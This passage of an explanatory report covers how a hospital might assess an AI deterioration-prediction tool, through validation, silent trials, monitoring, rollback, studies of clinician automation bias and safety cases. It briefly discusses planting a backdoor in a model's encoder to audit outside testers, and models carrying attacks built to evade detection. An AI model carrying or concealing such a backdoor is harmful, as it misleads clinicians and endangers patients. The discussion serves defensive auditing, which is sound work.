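The assessment would need to ask the vendor which patients' records were used for pretraining, because some vendors train on their customers' records. If the hospital's test patients were included, the encoder has already processed their histories, possibly including the outcomes it is supposed to predict, and the test could make the tool look better than it is. The hospital can avoid this by testing only on patients admitted after the vendor stopped collecting data, if the vendor discloses that date.

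Local validation should use only the patients for whom the tool is intended, since adding people who are about to go home can inflate the AUROC. Calibration matters most near the 10% threshold, where a small error changes who gets an alert. The assessment should also check how many patients in each subgroup deteriorate. If a subgroup includes only 20 of the 200 patients who deteriorate, its measured sensitivity is even less certain than that of the small hospital with 30 sepsis cases a year.

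Some subgroup checks are impossible because the hospital never recorded the patient information they require. In the Columbia data that Pang and colleagues used, race was missing for 61.7% of patients and ethnicity for 75.1%. A comparison by race could cover fewer than four in ten patients, and those patients may seek care more or less often than the rest.

A clean report from outside testers means little unless the hospital knows what problems they can detect. To check this, the hospital could send them three copies of the model, leaving the first unchanged, altering one row of the embedding table in the second, and planting a two-code backdoor in the encoder of the third, without telling them about the changes. If the testers miss both changes, finding nothing in the first copy is no reassurance. Preparing the third copy takes specialist skills, so a group of hospitals could share the cost,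 or a public laboratory could do it.

Goh and colleagues recommend that a hospital escalate a language model that fails a late check instead of just rejecting it, because a model that passed every earlier check may contain an attack designed to evade detection. The same rule would suit a prognosis model, because if one hospital returned a tampered encoder without reporting the tampering, the vendor's other customers would keep using it.

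### How far published evidence and reporting guidelines help

A vendor may offer published studies as evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covered AI devices that analyse eye images, found 131 studies of 36 products. Only 38% of the studies were independent of the manufacturer, and 27% reported which version of the model they had tested. Seven of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence. Prognosis models may have a better or worse record, but the hospital should ask which version each study tested, because a result for an earlier version is weak evidence about the one being offered.

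Evidence that tools help patients is even rarer. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose. TRIPOD+AI applies to studies that develop or test prediction models. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* summarises three others. CONSORT-AI applies to trial reports and SPIRIT-AI to trial plans, and both list the system's version, its inputs and outputs, the human operator's role and how researchers handle errors. DECIDE-AI applies to the first tests with clinicians and includes trust, failure modes and unintended effects.

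An assessor can use the items on these lists as questions for a vendor, and even an answer such as "we did not record the version" is useful. But the lists set no minimum performance, so a study could follow a guideline fully and still report a dangerous model.

### A silent trial

A silent trial runs the model on live data but hides its estimates from clinicians, so it tests the data feeds as well as the model. Mass General Brigham and Tufts ran one on Epic's sepsis model.

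The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto requires a silent trial between developing a model and testing it in patient care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how one such trial there prevented a serious failure. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on stored images but 0.50, no better than guessing, in the silent trial, where it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

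The team first suspected that the cause was a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.84 without any change to the model's design. After retraining the model on both sets of images, they ran a second silent trial, in which the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.92, depending on the version.

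This was an image model, but a prognosis model could fail in a similar way if a laboratory feed changed its units. The patients really had changed, which made it believable that they were the cause, though they were not. A hospital whose model does badly in a silent trial should therefore check the data feed before attributing the results to a change in its patients.

The recovered AUROC also did not show how many false alarms the model still raised. After the file format was corrected, the model flagged about 70% of the kidneys that did not need surgery, and after retraining, almost half. Kwong and colleagues had set the threshold for high sensitivity because a missed blockage is worse than an unnecessary test. That many false alerts from the invented ward tool would overwhelm the nurse, so its silent trial has to test the alert threshold as well as the AUROC.

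A three-month trial at the hypothetical hospital would include about 5,000 patients, 200 of whom would deteriorate. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, which proposes a similar trial for heart drugs, recommends measuring calibration, subgroup performance, dataset shift, missing data, delays and how often the model is used on patients it was not built for. A score based on laboratory results that arrive four hours late may look accurate in stored records but be useless on the ward. The hospital should also count alerts per shift and dropped codes.

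*Transforming sepsis management* raises the ethical objection that silent trials complicate informed consent, because the system may produce a prediction that staff could have acted on. This is a real difficulty if the model flags a patient who then dies. But before the trial, nobody knows whether the live estimates are accurate, and the Toronto model would have sent every child towards surgery. The hospital can limit the problem by ending the trial on a date set in advance and continuing to use its usual early-warning score throughout.

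A silent trial cannot show how clinicians will respond or whether patients do better, and it is too small to reveal a rare backdoor. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge these systems by patient outcomes. The hospital could next introduce the alerts on two wards, where staff can report problems directly to the team, and compare the results with those from similar wards that don't yet have the alerts.

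### Monitoring, rollback and a fallback

*Why digital health fails silently* notes that many serious failures of health software become visible only after hospitals start using it. For the invented tool, the number of alerts is the quickest warning sign. The hospital expects about 46 a week, and the count would usually vary by chance between 33 and 59. If a wrong unit doubled the alerts, staff could notice within a week. A week with no alerts would almost certainly mean that something was broken.

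Measuring missed cases takes longer. About 67 patients a month deteriorate, so in a single month a tool with a true sensitivity of 60% could easily appear to have 48% or 72%. A real fall to 50% might take several months to confirm. Counts of inputs, such as results without a unit or events without a token, can reveal a fault before it has harmed enough patients to show in the outcomes. None of these totals would reveal a trigger that affects two patients a year.

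*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after deployment, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice. It did find many papers calling for clear ownership, feedback and a plan for retiring models.

To roll back safely, the hospital has to save the code maps, tokeniser, encoder, head and alert threshold as one version, because an old head may not work with a new encoder. It should also rehearse the rollback before launch. After the files are restored, someone has to recalculate every current patient's score and examine the patients whom the faulty version failed to flag.

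During repairs to the AI tool, the ward needs another way to notice patients who are getting worse. In England the obvious choice is NEWS2, a score that nurses can calculate from vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes it as the recommended standard for adults across NHS England but says it produces many false positives. NEWS2 uses no laboratory results or diagnosis codes, so a wrong creatinine unit or a tampered diagnosis-code vector can't affect it. A fault in the electronic feed of vital signs could disable both NEWS2 and the AI tool, unless nurses still calculate NEWS2 by hand. The hospital should keep NEWS2 running all the time so that staff are practised with it when the AI tool fails.

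### Whether clinicians would catch a wrong prediction

Hospitals often name clinician review as the final safeguard. Experiments that gave clinicians deliberately wrong advice suggest that this review works well in some situations and badly in others.

| Participants | Wrong advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 medical students | No warning about a dangerous prescription | Missed 78% of errors, compared with 49% without software |
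| 457 hospital clinicians | Biased estimates of why a patient could not breathe | Accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points from about 73% |
| 27 radiologists | Wrong category for a mammogram | Very experienced readers were right 46% of the time, compared with 82% when the advice was right |
| 38 intensive-care doctors | Extreme drug doses | Stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations |

The first experiment is the most relevant to a missed alert. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had students in their final two years prescribe drugs with a simulated hospital system. Each of nine cases contained one serious error. When the software correctly warned about the error, students missed it in 8% of cases. When it failed to warn them, they missed more errors than students working without any software, even though they had been told that the alerts were occasionally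 wrong and that they should check a drug reference every time.

The faulty software also gave a false warning about a safe drug in the same case, which may have distracted the students from the real error, so the 29-point difference cannot be attributed to the missing alert alone. The participants were also students, and most rated their drug knowledge as only fair. Even so, the result suggests that a tool that fails unnoticed can be worse than no tool. If the invented hospital suspects a fault, it should switch the alerts off and tell the wards, because staff who know the tool is off may check more carefully.

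Explanations may not help clinicians when a model is biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 clinicians, half of whom saw a heatmap of the part of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. A reasonably accurate model improved their diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without the heatmap and 4.4 with it. A biased model made their diagnoses less accurate, and the heatmap did not correct this even when it highlighted something irrelevant. For example, one model attributed breathing problems to pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted low bone density.

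Experience gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which inexperienced readers were correct 80% of the time when the advice was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better but still made many errors. This comparison does not show how the radiologists would have done without advice. After ten cases with correct advice, meant to build trust, the advice was wrong in 12 of the next 40. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, wrong advice misled students most, and its influence decreased with experience.

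Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) report much more encouraging results for intensive-care doctors in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. They used a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors examined each of six patients and chose drug doses before they saw the supposed AI recommendation. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are included. When the nurse then argued for a different decision, the doctors changed their dose only 5% of the time.

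Several features of the study made the unsafe advice easier to catch. The doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. They had also committed to a dose before seeing the system's recommendation. The doctors looked more at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, but they did not check the patient's chart or monitor more often to find out what was wrong.

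*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 doctors from the same project. On average, the doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at the explanations. They did not clearly pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, although the study was too small to rule out a difference. A hospital should therefore not rely on a satisfaction survey to show that explanations protect patients.

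A false risk estimate is harder to notice than an extreme dose. An estimate of 2% looks normal on a ward where most patients have a low risk, and when no alert appears, the rapid-response nurse has no reason to visit. Clinician review therefore protects better against false alerts than against missed ones. Review can also block correct alerts. The intensive-care doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If the ward nurse dismissed correct alerts at the same rate, 139 of the 480 patients correctly flagged each year would not get the intended response.

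Before launch, the hospital can run a simulated shift in which some deteriorating patients have falsely low scores, and record whether nurses notice and how long it takes. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* is a protocol for a related simulation, intended to measure time to recognition, time to action and workload, and to provide results for a safety case.

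### Safety cases and the paperwork objection

The hazard table and its evidence would form the core of the hospital's safety case. The best-documented clinical example is *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which examines the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The study used AMLAS, a method that turns the hazards of a whole system into safety requirements for its machine-learning parts.

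Researchers defined four dangerous decisions, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. They counted how often each occurred at 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III, then retrained the system with a penalty for these decisions.

| Decision-maker | Dangerous decisions |
|---|---|
| Human clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 |

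The assessment led to a small improvement. The retrained system made 12% fewer dangerous decisions than the clinicians, but it still recommended a dangerous decision at nearly 19,000 points. The team counted these decisions in the training data, so results might differ for new patients.

The definition of danger is also debatable. Clinicians left very low blood pressure almost untreated 54% of the time, mostly in less ill patients. Festor and colleagues suggest the clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. If so, some of the "dangerous" decisions were reasonable care, and the penalty taught the system to avoid them. None of the four hazards involved tampering or faulty input data, so the assessment could not have found either problem. The team calls its approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself".

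Critics can object that a hospital could fill in a safety case's entire hazard table without running a single test, for instance by listing "staff training" as a control and a set of slides as the evidence. A long document could then make managers overconfident in the tool. The hospital's own staff usually write the safety case, and they may be under pressure to launch a product the hospital has already bought.

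A safety case can also become outdated. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* notes that health services often diverge from their intended operation, partly because staff have to adapt to problems as they arise. The invented hospital's safety case assumes that a nurse arrives within 30 minutes. It would still describe the system as safe if one nurse covered four wards at night and took two hours to arrive. According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, methods for building a safety case, such as AMLAS, help to show that the AI itself is safe but do not fully address how clinicians interact with it.

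None of these studies compares patient harm in hospitals with and without safety cases, so the benefit is plausible but unproven. The argument for writing a safety case is that it exposes gaps while they are still easy to fix. For example, someone filling in the owner column for the encoder might discover that nobody had agreed to check it after an update.

The hospital can make the safety assessment harder to fake by deciding in advance which results would stop the launch. It might refuse to launch if more than 1% of laboratory results lack a usable unit, or if nurses in a simulation miss more deteriorating patients with the tool than without it. An outside reviewer can then ask which tests failed and what the hospital changed in response. If none failed, the tool may be excellent or the tests may have been too easy, so the reviewer should examine the tests before signing.
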